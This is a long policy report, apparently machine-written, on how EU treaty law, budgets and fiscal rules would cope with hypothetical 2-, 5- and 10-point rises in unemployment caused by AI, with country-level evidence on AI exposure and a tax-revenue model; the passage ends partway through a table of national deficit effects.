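# Would the European Union hold together under a rapid AI-driven labor shock?

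## Who pays, who decides and what "holding together" means

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states and about 450 million inhabitants. Its members share a single market, in which goods, services, capital and workers cross borders freely, and 21 of them share a currency, the euro. The members have never merged their welfare states. When an office worker in Portugal or Finland loses a job, a national system pays the benefit under national law, mostly from national taxes and contributions.

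An AI labor shock would strain that arrangement. This means a rise in unemployment or a fall in labor income that AI causes too fast for workers and governments to adjust gradually. No such shock is visible in Europe's aggregate employment figures as of late 2026. The question is whether, if one came, member states would share the cost or protect themselves at one another's expense. This report uses three assumed rises in EU unemployment over three years as reference points, not forecasts: 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, or about 4.4, 11 and 22 million people.

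### Who pays

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) gives the Union sole power over customs, trade policy, the competition rules of the single market and, for euro members, monetary policy. The Union coordinates national employment policies, mainly through guidelines. On vocational training, it may only support national governments and may not harmonise their laws. Tax also remains largely national. Ministers can harmonise VAT, excise duties and other indirect taxes only by unanimous vote, and the article that lets most single-market law pass by majority excludes fiscal provisions and the rights of employees.

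National control over social security is tighter still. Under Article 153 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the Union may set minimum requirements for social security only if every government agrees. The article lets governments unanimously move some related subjects, such as protection against dismissal, to majority voting, but not social security. Even a unanimous measure must leave states free to define the basic principles of their social security systems and must not significantly upset those systems' finances.

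The governments that hold the powers over social protection also pay for it. In 2023 governments in the EU spent €3,309 billion on social protection, or 19.2% of GDP, according to Eurostat's *Government expenditure on social protection* (2025). More than half of that went on old age, mainly pensions. They spent €200 billion, or 1.2% of GDP, on unemployment. National spending varies widely. Finland spent 25.7% of its GDP on social protection and Ireland 8.1%, though the profits of foreign companies inflate Irish GDP and make the Irish share look smaller than it is. Under a wider measure that also counts health care, benefits came to 27.3% of EU GDP in 2024, according to the news site EUbusiness.

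By comparison, the EU budget for 2027 contains €199.7 billion in spending commitments, or 0.99% of the EU's gross national income (GNI, which is GDP adjusted for income flowing to and from other countries), according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). The entire budget is about as large as what governments spent on unemployment in 2023. If the EU cancelled every farm payment, research grant and regional fund and divided its whole budget among the 22 million people of the largest reference shock, each would get roughly €9,100 a year.

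*The Devil is in the Budget* (Guttenberg and Heckhausen 2026), a guide from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, puts EU spending in 2024 at €174 billion, or 0.97% of EU GDP. Including NextGenerationEU, the pandemic recovery package that the Commission financed by common borrowing, the total was €247 billion, or 1.38%. German public authorities at all levels spent €2,082 billion that year, more than eight times the larger EU figure. The Commission has proposed a budget of 1.26% of GNI for 2028–2034, which governments are still disputing. Even if they adopted it, EU spending would stay at the same order of magnitude.

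The EU budget is also slow to change. Governments and the European Parliament fix its ceilings for about seven years at a time, and most of each year's payments cover commitments made in earlier years. National unemployment spending responds much faster, because claims rise as soon as people lose their jobs. According to Eurostat, it rose from €180 billion in 2019 to €298 billion in 2020, when governments paid for large furlough schemes. That €118 billion increase equals about two-thirds of the EU's entire regular budget for 2024.

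The EU's assigned revenue sources, called own resources, include customs duties and contributions linked to VAT and plastic waste. National contributions in proportion to gross national income (GNI) cover the rest, and they bring in more than all the other sources together. A state whose income collapsed would therefore automatically pay somewhat less. But if AI raised profits while cutting payrolls, a country could have both more unemployed people and a higher national income, and its contribution would rise. A new European tax, on AI companies for instance, would not enlarge the budget by itself. Guttenberg and Heckhausen explain that the ceilings cap spending, so new revenue only reduces what governments owe under the GNI formula.

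### What the euro takes away

A country with its own currency has two ways to soften a slump that hits it harder than its neighbors. Its central bank can cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for firms, households and the government. Its currency can also fall, which makes its exports cheaper abroad without anyone having to renegotiate wages. Euro members have given up both. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets one interest rate for the whole currency area, and Spain cannot devalue against Germany.

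A weaker currency might help less in an AI shock than in an ordinary recession. Devaluation makes a country's workers cheaper relative to foreign workers, which does little for them if they are competing with software. The interest rate would still matter a great deal to a government borrowing to pay benefits. Article 123 of the treaty also forbids the ECB and the national central banks to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them, though its wording does not rule out buying bonds from investors who already hold them. The ECB's first duty under the treaty is price stability. It must support wider economic aims only where doing so does not conflict with that duty, and it may not take instructions from any government.

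That leaves national budgets to absorb most of the shock, and EU fiscal rules limit how much governments can borrow. The reference values are a deficit of 3% of GDP and public debt of 60% of GDP. Article 126 tolerates a larger deficit if the excess is exceptional and temporary and the deficit stays close to 3%. An excess caused by a sudden wave of job losses would probably count as exceptional. It would be harder to argue that the excess was temporary if the jobs were not coming back, and in the larger reference shocks the deficit might not stay close to 3%.

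National governments enforce the deficit rules on one another. The Council, where national ministers meet, decides whether a deficit is excessive, recommends a correction and can eventually fine a euro member, each time without counting the vote of the state concerned. At the earlier stages of this procedure, the Commission cannot use its ordinary power to take a government to court for breaking a rule. So the system works best when only one or two countries are in breach. If a shock pushed a dozen countries over the limit at once, many of the ministers voting on a country's deficit would represent governments that were also in breach.

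### Who decides

Most EU decisions need a qualified majority in the Council of the European Union. According to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favor. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research center, notes that a blocking minority must include at least four states, so the three largest countries cannot stop a measure by themselves. When a decision requires unanimity, any single government can block it. Abstaining does not block it, so a reluctant government can let a measure through without endorsing it.

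Most arguments about sharing costs begin with Article 125 of the treaty, often called the no-bailout clause. Under it, neither the Union nor any member state may "be liable for or assume the commitments" of another state's government, apart from mutual guarantees for a specific joint project. If Italy could not pay its bondholders, they would have no claim on the Dutch treasury. Nicolaides (2022), in a legal analysis of EU borrowing, concludes that member states can still assist a country in difficulty without formally violating the article. Such help is voluntary, so neither creditors nor a government in trouble can demand it.

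The Union can offer that help under Article 122, whose second paragraph allows financial assistance to a state "in difficulties" or under serious threat from natural disasters or "exceptional occurrences beyond its control". Mańko (2025) explains in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission proposes the assistance, the Council decides by qualified majority, and Parliament is only informed afterwards. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required unanimity for such assistance, except after natural disasters. The Council has used Article 122 for NextGenerationEU and for SURE, a temporary 2020 program that lent member states money for job-retention schemes (public wage support that lets firms cut hours without dismissing workers). Mańko also cites the legal scholar Bruno de Witte's view that "assistance" can mean loans or grants.

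A government could argue with some justice that an AI labor shock qualifies because it did not cause the shock and could not have stopped it. Others might answer that it had known for years that AI was coming, and that its own labor laws and training policy had made the damage worse. Duration is the more serious difficulty. In 2020 the Council's Legal Service argued that measures under the article's first paragraph, which covers economic measures in general, must be temporary and cannot replace the ordinary financing of EU policies. Merijn Chamon, in a study for the Parliament that Mańko draws on, urges caution about that reading, since the Council has twice used the paragraph to create permanent frameworks, one for emergency support and one for medical supplies. But both frameworks deal with temporary emergencies. A standing facility that switched on during a surge in unemployment and off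 again afterwards would fit that precedent fairly well, while indefinite support for people whose occupations had disappeared would not.

The ceiling on what the EU may collect from its members to meet its obligations also limits spending and lending under Article 122. A qualified majority can decide to spend or lend, but it cannot raise this ceiling, which is set in the own resources decision. Under Article 311, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), that decision needs unanimity in the Council and then the approval of every member state under its own constitutional rules, which in most countries means a vote in parliament. The ceiling on payments is normally 1.40% of GNI. The gap between it and the budget's own spending limits, known as headroom, guarantees EU debt, and in 2020 governments temporarily raised the ceiling to 2.00%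 so that the Commission could borrow for NextGenerationEU. A majority can therefore act quickly within the existing headroom, but each of the 27 governments, and most of their parliaments, can veto raising the ceiling to create more.

States that want to go further than the rest can also use enhanced cooperation, a procedure in the EU treaties. It lets a group of at least nine member states use the EU's institutions to adopt rules that bind only themselves, once the Council has concluded that the Union as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable time. The participants normally bear the cost. But such a group can insure its members against job losses only if some are likely to be paying in when others are drawing out, and the governments best able to pay have the least reason to join. Governments can also sign a separate treaty outside EU law, as the euro countries did in 2012 to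 set up their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism.

### Pooling, defection and the range of outcomes

Pooling means that member states jointly bear a cost, through common borrowing, guarantees, transfers or shared revenue. How much this helps the receiving state depends heavily on the form. A government that needs €10 billion for unemployment benefits might have to pay 4% interest on its own bonds. If the Commission borrows the money at 3% and lends it on at the same rate, the government saves €100 million a year but still owes €10 billion, and the other member states share the risk that it defaults. If the money comes as a grant, the government owes nothing and the other member states pay part of the €10 billion.

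A member state defects when it refuses, evades or undercuts a joint response, whether or not it leaves the EU. Much defection is lawful. The treaty gives each government the right to veto an increase in the EU's own resources. A rich government may also subsidise its firms on a scale that poorer neighbors cannot match, and Article 107 lets the Commission approve state aid meant to remedy "a serious disturbance in the economy of a Member State". Other forms of defection break the law, such as discriminating against workers from other member states or ignoring a court ruling.

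Here, the Union "holds together" as long as no member state leaves the EU or the euro and governments still obey common rules and court rulings. Several different situations meet that standard.

| Outcome | What governments do | Does the Union hold together? |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | Share the expense through grants, transfers or common revenue | Yes |
| Loans only | Borrow together and lend to states in need, which repay | Yes |
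| Smaller groups | Pool costs among the willing, while others stay out | Yes, if insiders and outsiders keep the common rules |
| Each state alone | Pay for their own unemployed and obey the rules | Yes, without solidarity |
| Non-compliance | Openly disregard fiscal, subsidy or free-movement rules, or court rulings | No, once it is lasting and widespread |
| Exit | Leave the euro or the EU | No |

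The rows can overlap. Governments might lend through the EU as a whole while a smaller group shares grants and one member flouts the subsidy rules. The fourth row deserves more attention than it usually gets. If every government obeyed the law but none helped its neighbors, the Union would pass the formal test even as some countries cut benefits during mass unemployment, and voters in those countries might stop accepting the rules.

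Distinguishing the fourth row from the fifth takes judgment. Governments lose cases at the EU's Court of Justice every year, and most of them comply in the end, sometimes late. The more serious case is a government that announces it will not comply and faces no visible penalty, because other governments then have less reason to obey. Exit is easier to recognise. The Treaty on European Union contains a procedure for leaving the EU, which the United Kingdom completed in 2020, but neither EU treaty has one for leaving the euro while staying in the EU. A government that wanted to set its own interest rate again would have to negotiate an exit from the euro or break the law.

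## How large and how uneven the job losses could be

The strain an AI labor shock would put on the European Union depends on how many people lost work, how quickly, and in which countries. Forecasts often start from what AI can do, which shows only which jobs are exposed. A job is exposed if AI could do a substantial share of its tasks. Adoption means that workers or firms use AI for those tasks, and displacement means that somebody loses a job, or fails to get one, as a result.

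A job's exposure to AI does not measure the risk of losing it. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) report in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* that economists and officials at a Brussels workshop in June complained that analysts often confuse the two. A hypothetical insurance office in Milan with 20 claims clerks would be highly exposed if AI could draft most of their letters and check most of their forms. But nothing would change if the software could not read the insurer's old database. If the clerks did use AI and each saved an hour a day, the insurer might cut two posts, but it might also process more claims, answer customers faster or let the clerks work less intensely. Even if it cut the posts, unemployment would rise only if the two clerks found no other work and kept looking.

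The widest evidence on whether workers in exposed occupations actually use AI comes from a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries by the EU agency Eurofound. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) finds that 12% of them used generative AI for their job, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. People in exposed occupations were much more likely to use it. The link was stronger for workers with a university education, more abstract work or a say in how their workplace ran, so adoption could differ a good deal between equally exposed workers. Henseke also compared similar occupations across countries with different levels of AI use and found no clearly detectable sign that AI had removed tasks from people's jobs or added new ones.

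Most of those interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and use has spread since. According to iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Greek news report on an ECB survey, 44% of euro area workers used AI tools at least weekly in August 2026 and about 18% used them daily at work. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of growth. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that in another ECB survey, 70% of euro area firms were using AI in late 2025, but only 7% were using it intensively.

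### What has happened to jobs so far

In October 2026 unemployment in the EU stood at 6.2%, or 13.87 million people, according to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026). That was 512,000 more than a year earlier, when the rate was 6.0%. Among people under 25 the rate was 15.9%, up from 15.5%.

Changes in national unemployment do not track AI use. Italy added about 207,000 unemployed people, two-fifths of the EU's increase, though Italians are less likely to use AI at work than Swedes or Dutch people. Over the same year, the unemployment rate stayed at 4.0% in the Netherlands and fell by 0.2 percentage points in Denmark and Sweden. This comparison proves little because many other things affect unemployment, but it makes it hard to argue that AI adoption was the main cause of the EU's increase.

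ECB economists Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared about 5,000 euro area firms, controlling for size, age, sector, country, turnover and profits. They found no significant difference in hiring and firing between firms that used AI and firms that did not, though heavy users were about 4% more likely to be hiring. Firms that used AI to cut labor costs did hire less and lay off more, but only 15% of AI-using firms gave that as a reason for using it.

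This is more reassuring about the typical firm than about the whole economy. A growing firm may both buy AI and hire people because business is good, and statistical controls only partly remove that effect. Also, if firms that use AI grow by taking customers from firms that don't, they will look like job creators even when total employment is falling.

Most researchers expect young workers to be hurt first, because a firm can stop hiring juniors long before it dismisses anyone. In the euro area, employment of people aged 15 to 24 fell by 18.6% in information and communication technology between early 2023 and early 2026, by 5.3% in professional services and by 3.1% in finance, according to *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand* (Chaloupka and Dias da Silva, 2026). Using the historical relation between growth and employment, the two ECB economists estimate that the economic slowdown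 explains most of the fall for young workers as a whole. Employment in the technology sector was weaker than the sector's output would predict, but the same has recently been true of manufacturing, which is less exposed to generative AI. Technology and other office-based firms had also hired unusually fast after the pandemic. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva conclude that the existing evidence is not enough to attribute the pattern to AI.

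American evidence is stronger and points to the same age group. Moder and Pommer (2026), in *AI and the US labour market*, describe small effects on total employment but growing evidence of harm to junior workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that the relative decline in the most exposed jobs is mainly among the youngest workers. One widely cited estimate puts this relative decline at 19% for people aged 22 to 25. But Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule*, point out that similar relative declines among young workers followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, so AI may not be the whole explanation.

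Meng and Chen mainly examine studies that found no clear effect of AI on employment. American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and they report that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working time. If employers had converted every saved hour into fewer jobs, employment in heavily exposed occupations would have fallen relative to other occupations by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent using AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated two employment comparisons that had found no clear decline. The more precise one was compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%, so it does not rule out even this extreme case. They chose parts of their method after seeing the results, and the calculation assumes that occupations respond alike. Still, while people use AI for about a twentieth of their hours, a noisy employment survey can miss a lot of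 displacement.

The same figures also limit how much displacement could have gone unnoticed. About 210 million people in the EU have jobs. If Europeans saved as much time with AI as Americans do, and every saved hour became a lost job, between 2.9 and 4.6 million jobs would disappear. Unemployment has risen by half a million in a year, from all causes, so most of the people displaced on that scale would have had to find other work or stop looking. The null results cannot rule out an early, hard-to-detect shift in who gets hired, but together with the unemployment figures they do rule out that mass unemployment from AI has already begun. In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, likewise calls the effects on employment and productivity "limited and uncertain".

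### Which countries are most vulnerable

*Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of member states. It uses 2024 survey data, with 700,000 observations in 26 countries, and scores workers' occupations on exposure to AI and on complementarity. The complementarity score, based on an approach from economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimates whether AI is more likely to help a worker or replace one. A judge and a filing clerk both work mainly with text, but a court would let AI assist the judge long before it let AI give the ruling.

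Rich service economies have the largest shares of workers exposed to AI. About two-thirds of workers in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Denmark are in high-exposure jobs, compared with under half in Romania, Bulgaria and Croatia, which have more manufacturing and manual work. After accounting for complementarity, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden do well because AI would probably assist many of their exposed workers. Greece and Italy do worst, although their overall exposure is unremarkable. Goodger and colleagues class 34% of Greek and 32% of Italian workers as likely to suffer, against 19% likely to benefit.

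The scores behind those percentages are relative to the EU average, so the Greek figure means that a third of workers have jobs with above-average exposure and below-average complementarity, not that a third are expected to lose them. *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that a second study, by OpenAI, found higher automation potential in Germany, Greece and Italy, and more jobs that AI could expand in Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands. OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in how people see it. Greece and Italy look vulnerable in both studies, but the findings differ for Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which Goodger and colleagues place among the countries with more exposed workers at risk.

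AI adoption has a different geographic pattern. Schaefer cites survey figures for early 2026 showing that 35.6% of workers in Sweden and the Netherlands used generative AI for work, compared with 28.1% in France, 25.6% in Italy and 43% in the United States. Goodger and colleagues report that the share of firms using AI ranges from under 5% in Romania to over 40% in Denmark. Some of the countries where people use AI most are also among those best placed to gain from it, while Italy has lower use and more replaceable jobs.

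The countries that use AI most might not lose the most jobs. AI tends to add to what people can do in the occupations that use it most readily, such as management, engineering and analysis. Countries with more of these jobs will have high AI use and relatively few job losses. Countries with more routine office work will have lower use at first, but their firms have more to gain from replacing people once they reorganise. AI can also cause job losses at firms that don't use it. If a Danish logistics company uses AI to halve its prices, a Greek competitor that still does its paperwork by hand may close.

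Over the past few decades, western companies have moved bookkeeping, payroll, IT support and customer calls to service centers in central and eastern European cities such as Kraków, Brno, Bucharest and Sofia. If a bank in Frankfurt starts using software to answer its customers, it can end its contract with a center in Bucharest. Romanian workers then lose their jobs because a German company adopted AI, and a survey of Romanian firms would record neither the adoption nor the job losses. The region's low average exposure to AI is also a poor guide to the risk these workers face, because the average includes far more people who work in factories and on farms.

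The effect on national unemployment would be moderate. Eurostat's unemployment counts and rates imply a labor force of about 17.7 million in Poland and 8.3 million in Romania. If each country lost 100,000 service-center jobs and nobody found other work, unemployment would rise by about 0.6 percentage points in Poland and 1.2 in Romania. It would rise much more in a city where these centers hire a large share of each year's graduates. Some centers might gain, because a Polish accountant with AI still costs less than a German accountant with AI.

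Employment law would affect when job losses appear and who bears them. Denmark makes dismissal relatively easy and supports people generously afterwards, whereas Italy and Portugal give permanent staff stronger protection. The same technology could therefore raise unemployment quickly and visibly in Denmark, while in Italy employers would first reduce hiring. Goodger and colleagues expect much of Europe to follow the Italian pattern, because collective agreements protect people who already have jobs and shift the adjustment onto those who do not. Italy's youth unemployment rate is already 21.8%.

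### How fast it could happen

The case for a fast shock is that AI is already capable and firms can adopt it with little investment. Frontier models match or exceed expert performance in many fields, and AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Exposure scores built around chatbots probably understate how much work these systems can take over. Two-thirds of the firms in Lebastard and Sondermann's survey had employees who used AI, but only a quarter had invested in it. An office can subscribe to an AI agent in an afternoon, while a factory that wants robots must order them and rebuild its production line.

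The people who build AI systems have made the boldest forecasts. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. For the EU, that would be a rise of roughly 4 to 14 percentage points from the present rate. Such forecasts deserve attention because AI developers see new models first, but also some caution because their companies profit when customers believe that AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka note that several AI leaders have since softened their predictions. Employers with no AI to sell make less dramatic forecasts, but more than a quarter of German firms expect AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to an Ifo Institute study reported by Reuters (2026).

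Dismissal rules would only partly slow job losses, because firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year to retirement and resignation, and replaces none of them, shrinks by 27% in three years. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates 300 people and a supply of AI workers competing for jobs at 25 firms. When AI costs 70% of a human wage, about 12 more people end up out of work than without it. When firing is so expensive that firms stop doing it, five of those jobs still disappear, because AI takes the new openings. The model holds wages fixed and its settings are invented, so the numbers do not transfer to any real country.

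The simulation also provides the best argument that job losses could be small. The outcome depended most on how strongly customers responded to lower prices. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when customers bought only a little more, but by 0.7 points or less when they bought a lot more and firms expanded. Both cases occur in real markets. Companies may order far more software if it gets cheaper, but few people will file more tax returns because the price of preparing them falls.

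Other obstacles are more mundane. Workers have to check and correct what AI produces, which uses up some of the time it saves. According to an EU survey that Schaefer cites, 45% of Europeans aged 16 to 74 lack basic digital skills. Unions negotiate over AI in collective agreements, and hiring and firing are slower than in the United States. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva also note that occupations exposed to AI increased their share of employment in Europe during an earlier wave of the technology, between 2011 and 2019. However, the AI of those years could not write a report or a computer program.

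Labor shortages offer only limited protection. Europe's working-age population is shrinking, so some jobs could disappear as their holders retire, without raising unemployment. But the labor market was already cooling in early 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area wage growth to slow despite record low unemployment* (2026), drawing on an ECB blog, reports that nearly seven million people in the euro area are on the margins of the labor force and about five million want more hours. Workers were also changing employers less often. A shortage of nurses or electricians also does little to help a 50-year-old payroll clerk within three years.

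The evidence so far fits the slow case better in Europe. Most firms now use AI lightly, and the slow case could stop holding if they began to redesign whole departments around it. A recession could trigger that change by forcing many firms to cut costs at once. Nobody can reliably estimate when that might happen, and some researchers have turned to fictional scenarios such as *Europe 2031* instead.

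### Three reference shocks

No model or survey produced the three reference shocks. They are assumptions, and none of them has a probability attached.

According to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.2%*, 13.043 million people in the EU were unemployed in December 2025, or 5.9% of the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). That implies a labor force of about 221 million, so each percentage point of unemployment is about 2.2 million people. The October 2026 figures imply a labor force closer to 224 million, but part of the difference may be rounding, since Eurostat gives the rate to one decimal place. Using the newer number would add only about 0.3 million to the largest shock.

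| Rise over three years | Additional unemployed | EU unemployment rate afterwards | Average yearly fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.4 million | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 points | 11 million | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 points | 22 million | 16.2% | 3.7% |

The third column starts from October's rate of 6.2%. The 5-point shock would raise the EU average to 11.2%, higher than the rate in any member state today, including Finland (10.5%) and Spain (10.3%). The number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 3.7 million a year, seven times the increase of the past 12 months.

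The last column helps show what each shock would require. If the labor force and working hours stay the same, employment falls when output per worker grows faster than total output. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over a decade. If Europe produced nothing extra with the gain, the upper figure would be slightly more than enough for the 2-point shock, while the 5-point shock would need about twice the upper figure and the 10-point shock about four times. The OECD made its estimate before today's AI agents existed, so the actual gain could be larger. Still, the largest shock requires both much faster automation than economists expected two years ago and very weak demand for whatever AI makes cheaper.

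The unemployment rate would also understate the damage. People who accept lower pay or shorter hours, or who give up looking for work, are not counted as unemployed, but governments would still lose tax revenue from them.

The distribution of a shock matters as much as its size. If the 11 million job losses of the 5-point shock were spread evenly, every country's unemployment rate would rise by 5 points. If half of them fell on Italy, Spain and Greece, which have a quarter of the EU's labor force, unemployment would rise by about 9.8 points in those three countries and about 3.3 points everywhere else. This example includes Italy and Greece because of their weak position in the exposure studies, and Spain because it already has one of the highest unemployment rates in the EU.

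| Country | Rate in October 2026 | Even spread: rate and additional unemployed | Concentrated: rate and additional unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 10.3% | 15.3%, 1.3 million | 20.1%, 2.5 million |
| Greece | 7.7% | 12.7%, 0.2 million | 17.5%, 0.5 million |
| Italy | 6.5% | 11.5%, 1.3 million | 16.3%, 2.5 million |
| France | 8.3% | 13.3%, 1.6 million | 11.6%, 1.1 million |
| Germany | 4.1% | 9.1%, 2.2 million | 7.4%, 1.4 million |
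| Netherlands | 4.0% | 9.0%, 0.5 million | 7.3%, 0.3 million |

Every country is affected whether the job losses are spread evenly across the EU or concentrated in some members. If they are spread evenly, every government has its own crisis and little to spare for others, but none can claim that its neighbors have escaped. If they are concentrated, Germany and the Netherlands have more room to help, but their voters have more reason to see the problem as somebody else's.

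If adoption mattered more than complementarity, the heaviest losses might fall on the rich countries that use AI most. But the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg together have only about 28 million workers. A 10-point rise in unemployment in all six would put 2.8 million people out of work, a quarter of the total in the 5-point shock. Most of the rest would have to come from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, which have nearly two-thirds of the EU's labor force. Germany alone has about a fifth, and it is grouped with Greece and Italy in OpenAI's study. A 10-point rise there would put 4.3 million more people out of work. Germany would then have the most newly unemployed people in the Union, and it is the country that others usually expect to guarantee a rescue.

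## What job losses would do to national budgets

Job losses would strain each government's own budget before it decided whether to help its neighbors. When someone loses a job, the state pays unemployment benefits and perhaps for housing support or training. It also loses the worker's income tax and the social contributions that the worker and employer paid. VAT receipts fall too, because the household spends less.

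Germany has long measured how unemployment affects both public spending and revenue. In *Druck auf öffentliche Budgets lässt nach*, a report from the German Institute for Employment Research (IAB), Bach and Spitznagel estimate that unemployment cost about €56 billion in 2011, compared with a situation in which nobody was unemployed. Spending, mostly on benefits, made up 55% of that cost, and lost taxes and contributions made up the other 45%.

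Unemployment also costs parts of the state that pay no unemployment benefit. Germany's total cost had grown to €67.5 billion by 2023, according to Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Gesamtfiskalische Kosten der registrierten Arbeitslosigkeit nach Kostenträger 2005*, a University of Duisburg-Essen data sheet based on IAB calculations. Federal, state and local governments bore half, the federal employment agency 26%, the pension insurers 15% and the health insurers 7%. The employment agency used up the reserves it had built before the pandemic and then needed federal money.

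Training would add to the cost, because the German figure excludes retraining and other active labor-market policy. If governments sent half of the 11 million people in the 5-point reference shock on courses costing €10,000 each, they would spend a one-time €55 billion more. They would also need more staff. Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Struktur der Ausgaben aus dem Haushalt der Bundesagentur für Arbeit 2025* shows that the German agency spent €26.7 billion on unemployment benefit in 2025 and €11.4 billion on administration and personnel.

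### Why AI profits may not replace the lost taxes

When a firm replaces workers with software, the money it saves becomes profit, lower prices or a payment to whoever owns the software, and governments can tax some of that. But European governments depend heavily on taxing work. They collected €7.1 trillion in taxes in 2024, or 39.4% of GDP, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tax revenue hits €7.1 trillion as labour taxes drive growth* (2026). Labor taxes, including social contributions, brought in 51.5% of the total, consumption taxes 26.8% and capital taxes 21.6% (European Commission, 2026).

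Bastani, Graetz and colleagues calculate in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) that EU governments took 37.0% of labor income and 19.6% of capital income in taxes in 2023. At those rates, if an insurer cut €10 million from its wage bill and the whole sum became profit, taxes on that money would fall from €3.7 million to just under €2 million, not counting any benefits the state then had to pay. The capital rate is a rough average, and the income it covers includes the earnings of self-employed people, much of which are pay for work.

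The money may also leave the country. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) mentions the EU's "limited presence in fast-growing, trade-intensive AI-related sectors". If the insurer spends its €10 million on a subscription from an American AI company, it can deduct the fee as a business expense, so its taxable profit does not rise. If the American company books its European sales in Dublin, Ireland might collect some tax while Germany supports the former claims clerks.

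### Growth without extra unemployment

Faster growth might still make up for all this, since even a lightly taxed economy brings in more money if it gets big enough. Bastani and colleagues built a model of the EU and each of its 27 members to test that. They start from the primary deficit, which leaves out interest on public debt. With their figures for the EU in 2023, the equation is:

deficit = *E* − 0.370 × *L* − 0.196 × (1 − *L*) − 0.196 × (1 − *E*) − *R*

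All the terms are shares of value added, a measure of output slightly smaller than GDP. *E* is spending on public services such as schools and hospitals (18.3%). *L* is labor's share of income (51.9%), and capital receives the rest. The three numbers are the tax rates on labor, capital and private consumption (the last two are equal by coincidence). *R* is other taxes minus pensions, cash benefits and other spending.

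If tax rates and *R* stay the same, AI can change the deficit in two ways. It can shift income from labor to capital, and each point that labor's share loses adds 0.174 points to the deficit, which is the difference between the tax rates on labor and capital. It can also change spending on public services, *E*. Each point that *E* gains adds 1.196 points to the deficit, because the government pays for the services and loses the tax on the private consumption they displace.

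In the model, AI lets capital do tasks that only people could do before, and each newly automated task at first costs 20% less. Capital initially does about 54% of private-sector tasks and 22% of public-service tasks. In the benchmark scenario, these shares rise by 5 and 2.5 percentage points. The increase is large, comparable to the fall in labor's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012, but Bastani and colleagues do not present the scenario as a forecast.

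The effect on the deficit depends on what governments do with public services. If services grow in line with what households want, output rises by 12%, but the deficit still rises by 0.87 points of value added. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, output rises by 14% and the deficit falls by 1.54 points.

A government could be worse off in an economy 12% larger because its revenue can grow more slowly than its costs. In an economy with €100 of value added, the first case raises wages from €51.9 to about €53.4 and capital income from €48.1 to about €59.2. Taxes on the two together rise from €28.6 to €31.3, or about 9.5%, while the economy grows by more than 12%. Public services grow by 11.3%, and each unit of them costs 1.5% more because they employ many people and wages have risen. Economists call this increase in unit cost Baumol's cost disease. It accounts for only 0.09 of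 the 0.87 points, and the tax base accounts for nearly all the rest.

The deficit also rises because, in the model, pensions and other cash benefits, which are part of *R*, grow as fast as the economy. Many governments link them to wages or prices instead. In the benchmark scenario, cash benefits would fall by about 1.5 points of value added if linked to wages and about 2.0 if linked to prices. Either fall would more than cancel the 0.87-point increase. So the pessimistic result holds only if pensioners and benefit claimants share fully in the gains from AI.

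The optimistic result has a political weakness, because private consumption would grow by 17% while people got no more teaching or hospital care than before. Governments could expand public services by 7.3% without changing the deficit, but voters who saw the economy grow by 12% might want more.

Automating public services faster would not solve the problem. If public services automated as fast as the private sector and still expanded with demand, the deficit would rise by 0.92 points rather than 0.87. Services would be cheaper to produce, but all the extra income would go to capital, and demand for services would rise as the economy grew. AI that helps teachers and doctors do more without replacing them would reduce the deficit.

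### Why some budgets would suffer more

Bastani and colleagues apply the same automation to every country, so the differences in their results come from national tax systems and the make-up of each economy, not from exposure to AI. When services follow demand, the increase in the deficit ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia. The gap between labor and capital taxes explains most of this variation. Slovakia taxes labor income at 38.3% and capital income at only 9.2%, so it loses a lot of revenue when income shifts from labor to capital.

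The last column below adds the European Commission's spring 2026 forecast of each country's deficit, which includes no AI shock.

| Country | Tax on labor / capital income | Change in deficit if services follow demand (points of value added) | Change if services are fixed (points of value added) | Forecast deficit in 2027 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 38.3% / 9.2% | +1.43 | −0.98 | 5.4 |
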